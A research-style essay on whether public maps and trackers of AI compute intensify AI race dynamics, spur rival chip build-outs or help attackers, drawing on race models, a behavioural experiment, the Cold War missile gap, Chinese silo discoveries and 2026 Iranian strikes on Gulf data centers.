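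The rival must also believe that it can still catch up. Ding notes that if the lead were insurmountable, news of progress would discourage investment, which is close to what Emery-Xu and colleagues find about wide gaps. In Ding's model, the laboratory chooses what its rival can observe. The models by Emery-Xu and colleagues, by Fudenberg and Koh, and by Biais, Landier and Vives (another from 2026) take what rivals can observe as given.

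### People in a simplified race

The models assume players who calculate perfectly, so it helps to know how real people behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds.

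The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental currency. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Even with the 90% maximum, choosing Unsafe occasionally was tempting. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, one Unsafe choice would win the whole prize, with a 10% risk of a setback.

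The data supported neither of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before the experiment. They had expected players to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they had expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices.

They then explored what else might explain the choices, using 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, this multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. Players were less likely to choose Unsafe when they were ahead, with each step of lead cutting the odds by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048).

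The evidence about the lead is fragile. Its p-value is barely below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and rises to 0.113 when the model leaves out each player's first choice. The estimate also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the same model gives a coefficient of +0.170, which gives no sign that a lead made such players more careful. The finding about copying a rival is statistically stronger, but it too came from a search through the data after the planned tests had failed. Each player's choices also depended on the whole history of the race, so neither coefficient measures cause and effect.

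The experiment is even weaker evidence on whether to publish compute data, because Fernández Domingos and Han never varied what players knew. Every player could see the rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. To find out whether information makes people reckless, researchers would have to hide the rival's progress from some pairs and compare how those pairs and the others behaved. The experiment also differs from AI development because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while an AI disaster could harm everyone.

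Players responded most clearly to whether their rival had been careful. A developer who knows that a competitor owns more chips still doesn't know whether it skipped its safety tests. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that better transparency and monitoring could reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour, and that future experiments should test this.

### From a rival's chips to a rival's capability

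In the models with public information, each side knows the other's capability exactly, whereas a compute tracker provides only a noisy estimate of one input to capability. Developers differ in their methods, data and staff, and in how much of their compute they devote to the next model, so a company with half as many chips as its rival may be ahead or close to a breakthrough.

Because public estimates of compute are noisy, they are better at showing whether a gap is wide or narrow than at showing who leads a close race. The American lead over China is too large for errors of this kind to hide. Epoch AI's estimates can't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute at the end of 2025, but they do suggest that the two were close. In models of AI races, teams become less careful when they learn that a rival is close, so even noisy estimates can still be dangerous.

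Without a tracker, rivals may rely on less accurate information. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival's capability may invest too much in its own, making the race riskier than if both knew the truth. For example, a competitor who believed Musk's gigawatt claim about Colossus 2 would have overestimated the site about fourfold. Publishing the lower figure could have reduced the pressure on that competitor.

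The effect of public tracking also depends heavily on what rivals already know. Leading developers that can estimate one another's compute are already close to the public-knowledge case, so the comparison with private knowledge matters mainly for companies and governments that can't. None of these models covers a race in which only one side can see the other, even though American sites are much better documented than Chinese ones.

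The models also assume that enmity stays the same when information changes. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they may need for an agreement. Their formulas can be used to calculate how far enmity would have to fall to offset the harm from publicity. In the example with µ = 2 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 1/3 under private knowledge and 5/12 under public knowledge. If openness also reduced enmity from 1 to about 0.76, the risk under public knowledge would fall to 1/3, and any further reduction would make openness safer than secrecy. If publicity increased hostility instead, the risk would rise further.

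In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that learns it is behind can respond only by taking fewer precautions, because its capability is fixed. A real company or government can also buy more chips. Buying more could reduce the pressure to skip precautions, or it could lead the rival to buy more too.

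## Do published figures lead rivals to build more?

A company or government that learns it is behind may respond by buying more compute, whether or not it also becomes less careful. Critics of tracking who make this argument claim that someone saw a published estimate of a rival's compute and then bought chips or buildings they would not otherwise have bought. This is hard to show because AI companies were expanding quickly long before anyone mapped their sites. A company that doubled its compute in the year after reading Epoch AI's data center hub may have been following plans it already had.

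Suppose a company plans to buy 500,000 chips, reads that a rival has ordered 800,000, and raises its own order to 600,000. Publication caused only the extra 100,000. If chip makers are already selling everything they can produce, those chips may come out of another customer's share until production expands, so publication could at first change who gets chips without changing how many are made.

Companies in other industries seem to react to one another's figures. Ding cites Heinle and colleagues (2025), who found that a company's short-term earnings forecasts attract investment from rivals because the forecasts suggest good long-term prospects in the same market. But a lead that looks too large to close can discourage rivals, so a large compute figure could attract competitors or deter them.

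### Where the figures come from

Rivals learn about one another's compute from company announcements, independent trackers and officials who cite a gap in compute between countries. Company announcements can state what a company intends to build years from now, which satellite images can't show. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the company would invest $60–65 billion that year, much of it in AI.

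Meta had told investors the previous October to expect significant growth in capital spending in 2025, and it probably could not have drawn up a budget of that size in the three days between Stargate's announcement and its own statement. The statement looks like a reply to Stargate, which may have influenced its timing and wording without adding much to the planned spending.

Trackers' forecasts also draw on companies' announcements. Pilz and colleagues projected from past growth that the leading cluster in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. They cited Stargate as evidence that companies could raise that much money. A competitor that took the projection as a target would be responding partly to OpenAI's publicity.

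Executives read independent trackers' rankings and sometimes quote them to boast about their companies. In July 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute, and cited a SemiAnalysis report that Meta was on track to be the first AI lab with a cluster of more than 1 GW. SemiAnalysis is a paid research firm and its report concerned Meta's own lead, so this example doesn't show that a rival's compute caused the spending.

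Arguments about national gaps often concern electricity. In October 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of an "electron gap" because China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51 GW. It urged the government to help build 100 GW a year. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also contrasted a stagnant American power supply with China's growing grid. Neither comparison required a tracker of AI compute, and generating capacity is a poor indicator of compute, since most of China's new power plants serve other customers.

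In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He said the figure was the Commerce Department's own assessment and warned against taking comfort from it, because China was investing heavily to catch up. Even a figure that showed a large American lead could therefore be used to argue for urgency.

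None of these figures came from a free public tracker. There is also no well-known case of a Chinese official using a published estimate of American compute to justify spending. Chinese planners may use such estimates in private, but American export controls already give them a strong reason to expand domestic chip production.

### A rumour and 10,000 agents

Ding gives a recent example of how fast an AI company can react to news about a rival. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Ding, OpenAI had launched a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of an outside breakthrough.

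OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes a faster reaction that was less targeted at first. It reports that OpenAI staff heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They then set a powerful new model, in training since 28 August, to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They moved most of their resources to Navier–Stokes only after nearly 100 AI agents had solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. The group that found the Navier–Stokes solution had around 10,000 agents running at once, and finished about 88 hours after the first agents had started.

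*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the rumours were about models made by Anthropic, a competitor, and that "we were curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI executives said that solving the problem cost millions of dollars.

The rumour was also wrong, because Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof, when it contacted them to propose a joint announcement. It had committed millions of dollars' worth of compute partly because it overestimated what its rival had done.

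Buckmaster disputes part of this history. He told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, and alleged that news of his work led it to concentrate on "forcing", a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. On either account, the news changed how OpenAI used its compute. But the news was about a mathematical result rather than a chip count, and OpenAI responded by moving compute from one task to another. Buying chips and constructing buildings takes far longer and costs far more, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a published compute total would lead a company to do either.

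A second episode in Ding's paper shows why quick reactions can be hard to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded a programme that gave trusted cybersecurity users access to its models. But that programme had existed since February, and Ding concludes that public records are not enough to tell whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

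### The missile gap

The best historical test of whether estimates drive a build-up is the "missile gap" of the Cold War. Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. The gap did not exist, but American intelligence estimates had made it seem plausible.

In December 1957, two months after the launch of Sputnik, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960, they expected it to have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), based on a review by the analyst Howard Stoertz, explains that the agencies would have preferred not to give numbers, but defence planners needed them. The agencies could not watch most of the areas where the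 Soviet Union might put missiles, and reasoned that missiles could be there even without firm evidence of them.

Institutional interests may also have affected the estimates. According to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA historical collection, the US Air Force forecast in 1960 that the Soviets would have about 200 ICBMs in mid-1961, while the Army and Navy forecast about 50. The Air Force stood to gain most from a larger American missile programme. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately, so missing data can't fully explain the American errors.

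Soviet announcements made matters worse. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. The CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June, according to an essay by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter in the same collection. Khrushchev was exaggerating Soviet strength, much as companies may exaggerate their data centers, and the agencies had no good way to check.

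In August 1960, the first fully successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. As coverage grew over the following year, analysts found that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The secret estimate, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), calls the change a "sharp downward revision". The earlier forecast of 140 to 200 had been too high by a factor of 5.6 to 20, and later analysis suggested that even the new range was a little high. By the end of June 1961, the United States had 42 ICBMs and 80 missiles on Polaris submarines.

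### What the missile estimates did to spending

The United States began building more before it learned that the estimates were wrong. Bird and Bird report that the first Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik led it to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Those were visible Soviet achievements, so the reaction didn't depend on a count of missiles. The estimates had more influence on politics in the following years. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defence in 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that somebody had leaked the Air Force's estimate to Congress, and that the supposed gap became a major issue in the 1960 election.

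John F. Kennedy won that election after campaigning on the gap. Soon after taking office, he ordered the military to speed up Polaris and the "entire missile program" (U.S. Naval Institute, 1961), and McNamara planned to bring Polaris forward by nine to ten months. Kennedy's 1961 programme also added ten Polaris submarines, for a total of 29, and 150 Minuteman ICBMs, according to Time's *Defense*.

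American leaders still planned a much larger missile force after learning that the United States was ahead, which suggests that ignorance alone did not drive the build-up. McNamara recalled concluding within three or four weeks of taking office that there was a gap in America's favour, and official estimates showed the same that September. Around that time, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended increasing American ICBMs and Polaris missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967, though it put the existing Soviet force at only 25 to 50 launchers. Including bombers and other long-range nuclear forces, the plan would cost $31.3 billion over the five fiscal years from 1963.

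McNamara was planning for missiles the Soviet Union might build later. He expected it to have 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964, but noted that the number would depend on what the United States did and on decisions Soviet leaders might not have made yet. To be safe, he expanded production capacity to more than 60 Minuteman missiles a month. McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, said that security required "assuming a worst plausible case" and that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

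An accurate count of today's AI chips has the same weakness. It can correct an exaggerated claim about what a rival owns now, but a company deciding what to order for 2028 also wants to know what its rival will own then. Epoch AI's projections from permits and construction progress address that question, but they are much less certain than a count of existing chips. A projection that is too high could lead a competitor to overbuild, as the forecasts of Soviet missiles did.

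Better information may still have kept the American build-up smaller. According to McNamara's memorandum, the services' own plans would have raised the 1967 missile total to 3,569 and cost $9.7 billion more than his. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen and later asked for 2,000. McNamara and Gilpatric recommended 1,000, the number in place by 1967. The low Soviet missile count presumably made that number easier to defend, but McNamara argued mainly that extra missiles would destroy few additional targets.

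The figure of 10 to 25 launchers stayed secret, but the conclusion that the missile gap favoured the United States became public. McNamara told reporters so in February 1961, believing the conversation was off the record, and it made the evening headlines. Gilpatric told WGBH that this embarrassed the White House. By October the administration had decided to publicise American superiority. Gilpatric gave a speech, which Kennedy had read in advance, to reassure allies and deter Khrushchev during the Berlin crisis.

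This makes the missile gap a useful case for judging partial disclosure. The US government said in a speech which side was ahead, without revealing how many Soviet launchers it had found. Within a year the Soviet Union had shipped shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and historians often list its inferiority in ICBMs among the motives. Soviet leaders already knew they were behind, but they learned from the speech that the Americans knew too, so they could no longer bluff. A published compute total could similarly stop a weaker country from benefiting when rivals overestimate it, and give it a reason to build.

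The missile gap is stronger evidence against inflated estimates than against accurate ones. The most alarming figure was leaked to the public without the evidence needed to judge it, and secrecy about the sources made it harder to challenge. People with an interest in higher spending could quote it freely. But the build-up after the correction shows that a government can decide to buy more missiles even when it knows it is well ahead.

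### Missile silos in the Chinese desert

A closer parallel to compute tracking came in 2021, when independent researchers used commercial satellite images to find Chinese missile silos. In June, analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies identified 119 apparent silos under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field, apparently of similar size, near Hami in Xinjiang.

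US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, responded on social media that "the public has discovered what we have been saying all along". American military planners therefore probably learned little from the discovery. But officials could discuss this evidence in public without exposing their own satellites, and they used it to support their warnings about China's nuclear expansion.

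Arms-control analysts drew different conclusions from the same pictures. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute suggested that China might be planning a shell game, moving a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to target every silo. In that case, counting one missile per silo would greatly overstate the Chinese force. The Federation's researchers warned that the silos would strengthen opponents of arms control, and pointed out that the United States would still have far more warheads even if China filled every silo.

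The discovery influenced the debate, but nobody has shown that it caused the United States to buy a missile. The Air Force had awarded the main development contract for its next ICBM in September 2020, nine months before the first silo field became public. The danger Lewis raised, that empty silos get counted as missiles, may be more relevant to compute tracking. Counting a finished data center as if it were already full of chips is a similar mistake, and both make a rival look stronger than it is.

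### When talk of a race does the harm

People can use even an accurate figure to support a misleading story. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, argue that describing AI development as a race is risky even if no race follows. A government that believes it is racing may cut corners on safety and regulation, or treat a rival's ordinary commercial progress as a threat, making conflict more likely. They accept that the language partly reflected real events, such as companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's stated ambition to lead the world in AI.

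By this argument, how a compute figure is presented can matter as much as the figure itself. From the dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues, a journalist could accurately report either that the United States leads China five to one or that China has risen to second place. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could use such data to assess their "national competitiveness", which invites comparison with rivals. A government could also use the data to plan its power grid, which doesn't require ranking countries.

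Race rhetoric doesn't depend on trackers, however. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who, in an essay opposing safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. His claim contains no compute figure that a tracker could have supplied or corrected. The article draws on research that ÓhÉigeartaigh helped to write, so it extends the 2018 argument but doesn't independently confirm it.

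An essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) also challenges the picture of AI as a contest that only one side can win, and warns that the picture's influence doesn't depend mainly on its accuracy. If so, better data will do little to weaken it. But data can still make specific exaggerations harder to defend. A politician who said that China had overtaken the United States in AI compute would have to explain why public estimates put the United States several times ahead. Withholding those estimates would make the claim easier to defend without reducing the motive for making it.

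Trackers can reduce the risk without withholding anything by giving ranges, stating how much of the world they cover and not presenting countries as competitors. Residents and treaty negotiators lose nothing from these choices. The effect on companies would be smaller, because they can easily turn a table of sites into a ranking.

### How to test the claim

A researcher could compare companies' spending plans before and after a tracker publishes, but a simple comparison would mislead. The leading clusters keep getting faster whether or not anyone publishes anything. The researcher would have to look for departures from that trend, and for bigger departures where the published figure was a bigger surprise:

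Change in planned purchases = expected change + b × surprise + other influences

The surprise is the published estimate of a rival's compute minus the company's earlier estimate, and b measures how strongly the company reacts. If a company thought its rival had 1 million chips and a tracker reported 1.3 million, the surprise would be 300,000. If b were 0.2, the company would order 60,000 more chips than it had planned. If b were zero, publication would have no effect, however much both companies were building.

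Rivals' beliefs before publication are the hardest part to measure. A company that subscribes to a commercial database may find nothing new in a free one, so researchers could compare subscribers with companies and governments without access. They should also look at spending forecasts, chip orders and permit applications instead of finished data centers, which appear years after the decision to build them. Ding similarly argues that to show a rival sped up after a safety warning, researchers must compare its actions with the compute and deployment schedules it already had. Those schedules are mostly confidential, though court cases and share filings sometimes reveal them. McNamara's memorandum is similarly valuable because it records both the estimates he used and the purchases he recommended.

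Company announcements need a separate analysis, because companies choose when to make them. A developer may announce a huge data center when investors are enthusiastic about AI, and the same enthusiasm may lead its rivals to spend more. A tracker could avoid this problem by choosing at random which newly discovered sites to publish immediately and which to hold back for three months. Researchers could then check whether rivals changed their plans sooner when a site was published immediately. Only a handful of companies can build at this scale, and each site is a small part of the total, so the experiment would detect only large effects.

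Downward corrections offer another test, because if high figures push rivals to build more, lower ones should sometimes lead them to build less. One case to examine is Epoch AI's correction of Musk's gigawatt claim about Colossus 2. Competitors' internal forecasts from the weeks before and after would show whether any had believed Musk and, if so, whether they cut or postponed an order after the correction.

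## Would attackers find data centers without public maps?

A public map makes an attack more likely or more damaging only if it gives the attacker information that company announcements, news reports and satellite images don't. How much it adds depends on whether the attacker is a major power with its own satellites, a smaller state or armed group that has to buy satellite images, or a person acting alone. The best evidence so far comes from the 2026 war in the Gulf, when Iran attacked data centers, threatened others by name and publicly gave its reasons.

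### The strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Amazon first said that falling "objects" had caused a fire on 1 March at one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). By the next evening it blamed drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the UAE and that a strike "in close proximity" had damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026).

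Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones so that customers can switch to another when one fails. Two went offline. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, as calling the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that banks, payment firms and ride-hailing services across the Gulf lost service. A ranking of AI data centers by compute would probably have been little help in identifying these buildings, which mattered because everyday services depended on them.

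Iran's own statements are part of the evidence that it aimed at Amazon. Its state media claimed that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces, had targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Stray weapons were also hitting Gulf cities at the time, but two direct hits on one company's buildings in a single day are unlikely to be accidents. By Amazon's account, however, the Bahrain facility was not one of those two buildings, and the drone there only landed nearby. It is not publicly known how Iran located any of the three.

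On 23 March, Amazon said that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain operation for the second time in a month (Bensinger, Reuters, 2026, *Amazon Says AWS’s Bahrain Region Disrupted Following Drone Activity*). AFP reported the next day that the company had confirmed the disruption but would not say which site it meant or whether anything had hit it (*Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). During a later truce, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Amazon's status page, that repairs to the company's Gulf data centers would take months (*Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*).

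### Named companies and disputed claims

On 31 March the Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies that it would treat as military targets. The list, which IntelliNews gives in full, includes Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The Guard accused technology and AI companies of helping to design and track assassinations, and threatened to hit one listed company's facility for every further assassination in Iran. Sixteen of the companies were American and two were based in the UAE, as w.media's *Iran threatens US tech companies, Trump says war objectives “nearing completion”* (2026) pointed out, though many reports described all 18 as American.

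The Guard seems to have chosen companies for their supposed part in the war or for their fame, rather than for how much compute they have. The list includes the bank JP Morgan, the aircraft maker Boeing and the car maker Tesla, but omits Amazon, whose buildings Iran had already hit.

On 2 April Iran claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai. The city's media office called this "fake news", but a day later it confirmed that debris from an intercepted weapon had fallen on the facade of an Oracle building, injuring nobody. Both statements appear in w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026), and they leave the strike on a data center unconfirmed. Bahrain's interior ministry also reported fires on 1 and 5 April and blamed both on Iranian aggression. It didn't identify the sites, so they may have had nothing to do with technology companies.

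### The threat to Stargate UAE

On 3 April the Guard released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a data center in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and that should eventually draw 1 GW. Ebrahim Zolfaghari, an Iranian military spokesman, said that Iran would attack the site if the United States carried out its threat to bomb Iranian power plants. The video zoomed in on the site in Google's map service and then showed a clear night-time view of the buildings. The caption read, "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."

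Google may not have hidden anything. The Next Web describes the first view of the site as blurred, but TechSpot describes a "seemingly empty spot", which could mean the picture was old. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, builders began clearing the land in June 2025, so any earlier photograph would show bare desert.

The builders had publicized the project. They announced it in May 2025, when The Times of Israel reported that it would stand on a site of ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. In October G42 released a time-lapse video of the foundations and cranes, which The Circuit described in *UAE’s Stargate AI project takes shape in partnership with U.S.*. The UAE's state news agency supplied a construction photograph for Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The commercial directory Data Center Map lists two of the buildings separately.

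Obscuring the site in one map service would therefore have protected it very little. The video also does not prove that Iran has exceptional intelligence capabilities, because a military that wants to appear to know everything has good reason to present a heavily advertised building site as a secret it uncovered.

There is no sign that a free compute tracker helped. Epoch AI's hub opened in November 2025 with only American sites, so it must have added Stargate UAE later, but it is unclear whether that was before or after the video. Its only sharp picture of the site dates from that November. Epoch AI also forecasts 200 MW by December 2026 and the full gigawatt by January 2028, but G42 had already given much the same schedule in The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), with the first 200 MW in 2026 and the rest within three years.

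The choice of target also suggests that the threat did not rely on a tracker. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE currently has no compute, so anyone using a tracker to find the attack that would most damage AI development would have chosen a site with working chips. Stargate UAE was a good target for a threat because its owners had publicised it so well. It was expected to cost more than $30 billion and had famous American partners, whose chief executives appeared in the video.

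This evidence is about one fairly capable state, Iran, which probably has access to more satellite imagery than it could buy. *When Satellite Data Becomes a Weapon*, an article on wartime imagery, reports that Russia and China increasingly share satellite access with Iran. That sharing would also weaken measures such as Planet Labs' limits on its own images. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in March that Iran had expanded its target list to 29 technology facilities in four countries, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). A poorer or less organised attacker might have depended much more on other people's research.

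Iran did not carry out the threat, and a ceasefire began within a week. But in September six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was still revising its plans for the whole 5 GW campus that includes Stargate UAE (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)). According to Stan's summary of the report in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026), the country would build a network of smaller, reinforced sites instead of a single campus.

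Spreading data centers across smaller sites could make public maps more dangerous, because a ten-square-mile campus is easy to find but a smaller building can look like a warehouse. If the UAE doesn't announce where the new sites are, a tracker that identified them would give an attacker information that was hard to get elsewhere.

### Attacks in the United States and Europe

The clearest recent case in the United States is an explosion at a substation in Mesa, Arizona, that served a nearby data center. A grand jury indicted a 23-year-old man over it in November 2026. Prosecutors say that he injured himself and caused almost $148,000 of damage (The Phoenix Focal's *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026)). The charges are unproven, and the location alone doesn't prove that he meant to harm the data center rather than the electricity company.

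Local officials who approve data centers have also faced threats, and residents have been arrested at public meetings, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026). People in these disputes usually know where the site is because it is near their homes, so a national map would add little for them. Secrecy may even make the conflict worse, as it did over Project Blue in Tucson.

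In the closest European case, arsonists attacked a ground station in Poland on 23 September 2026 that serves Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network. Turkish police made 85 arrests in the investigation, according to DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack*. The case shows that people in Europe are attacking communications infrastructure, but not how an attacker would find an AI data center.

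No one is publicly known to have used a compute tracker to attack or plan an attack on a data center in the United States or Europe in 2025 or 2026. This is mildly reassuring, but there have been too few attacks to rule out a modest risk. Investigators also don't always publish what a suspect read, and free trackers with detailed site data have existed only since late 2025.

### Why a government might want to hit a data center

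Brookings, a Washington research institute, lists physical attack among the risks of building American AI data centers abroad, along with espionage, foreign legal powers and dependence on the host country. It calls data centers "costly to conceal" and worries most about how much value a single building can hold. Reinforced walls, underground construction and air defenses are expensive and may not stop a long campaign by cheap drones. No agreement with the host government can guarantee a building's safety either.

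Its August 2026 paper sets out questions for later research, so it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. It also covers where to build data centers rather than what to publish about them. But its reasoning implies that secrecy could protect a very large site only briefly. If a company can't conceal the building at a reasonable cost, leaving it off a map mainly affects people who make little effort to find it.

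*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) examines how countries might compete once AI becomes a source of national power. Timothy Clancy works at a University of Maryland security laboratory and Asmeret Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research on American nuclear weapons. In their diagram of causes and effects, a country's AI capacity stops growing when it runs short of chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers. The country can get more of the scarce input, while a rival can try to make the shortage worse. Clancy and Naugle compare data centers with the airfields and missile silos that both sides listed as targets during the Cold War.

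By this reasoning, a hostile government would benefit most from knowing which input is already scarce, which could help it more than a list of the largest sites. Some public trackers provide part of this information. The University of Virginia's map, for instance, shows each facility's power, water and local opposition. Clancy and Naugle warn that foreign propaganda could inflame existing resentment of data centers and of the power and water projects that serve them. A map of local opposition would show propagandists where to start, although they could also learn this from local newspapers.

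The model has no numbers yet, so it can show how an attack might fit into a wider rivalry but not whether one is likely. It also starts from the assumption that AI is an instrument of national power, which makes conflict over data centers a natural result.

The study also shows how much work a compiled map can save. To estimate the size of AI data centers, Clancy and Naugle used the 11 sites in Epoch AI's hub that had complete figures for compute, power and cost, and calculated other quantities from them. Epoch AI then put New Carlisle at 751 MW. Multiplying that by an average of 0.61 litres of cooling water per kilowatt-hour gives about 458,000 litres an hour. Two security researchers found a free dataset good enough for an unclassified study, so less well-equipped readers would probably find it useful too. But figures calculated from industry averages reveal nothing new about a particular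 site, and New Carlisle might use far more or far less water than this estimate.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Everything so far assumes that it is bad for a hostile government to know where a country's data centers are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that between great powers, this knowledge could help keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

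Hendrycks and his coauthors start their argument from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built it alone could dominate all the others if it kept control of it, and would put everybody in danger if it didn't. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, by sabotage if necessary. A state that expects this has little to gain from racing for dominance, because its rivals would disable the project before it finished. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

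Rivals can't threaten a project they can't find. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a national superintelligence project would be "easily observed by satellite", and that building it underground would be a poor way to hide it. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also recommend more transparency about data centers than satellites provide, and cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to look for military preparations.

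If they are right, hiding large sites could be dangerous. A government that couldn't find its rival's data centers might assume the worst and build faster, or attack whatever it could find.

Rivals can see the building, but their main difficulty is working out what the chips inside are doing. The Federation of American Scientists explains that satellite images of a running site may show little sign of activity beyond parked cars. A gigawatt campus may be training a dangerous new model, answering questions from millions of customers, or both. A secret project could also use chips at several campuses, none of which would look unusual.

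Suppose a government values stopping a real dash for dominance at 10 units, and counts the sabotage of a harmless data center as a loss of 5. If p is the probability that the site hosts such a project, sabotage pays when

10p > 5(1 − p)

or when p is more than one-third. A map that shows the campus is very large barely changes p, because popular consumer services need very large campuses too. The government could therefore attack a harmless site or leave a dangerous one alone, and its rival couldn't be sure that restraint would keep its own data centers safe. Deterrence works badly if good behaviour brings no safety.

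Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and want states to distinguish destabilising projects from everyday services. They suggest that the threat of sabotage would give rivals a reason to accept inspections, and that in future an AI system might inspect the code on site and report only whether the project kept to its declared limits. All of this requires information that no public map contains. The great powers already know where one another's largest sites are, and could exchange further details privately. Publishing such information would also inform armed groups, which might not be deterred because they have no data centers to lose.

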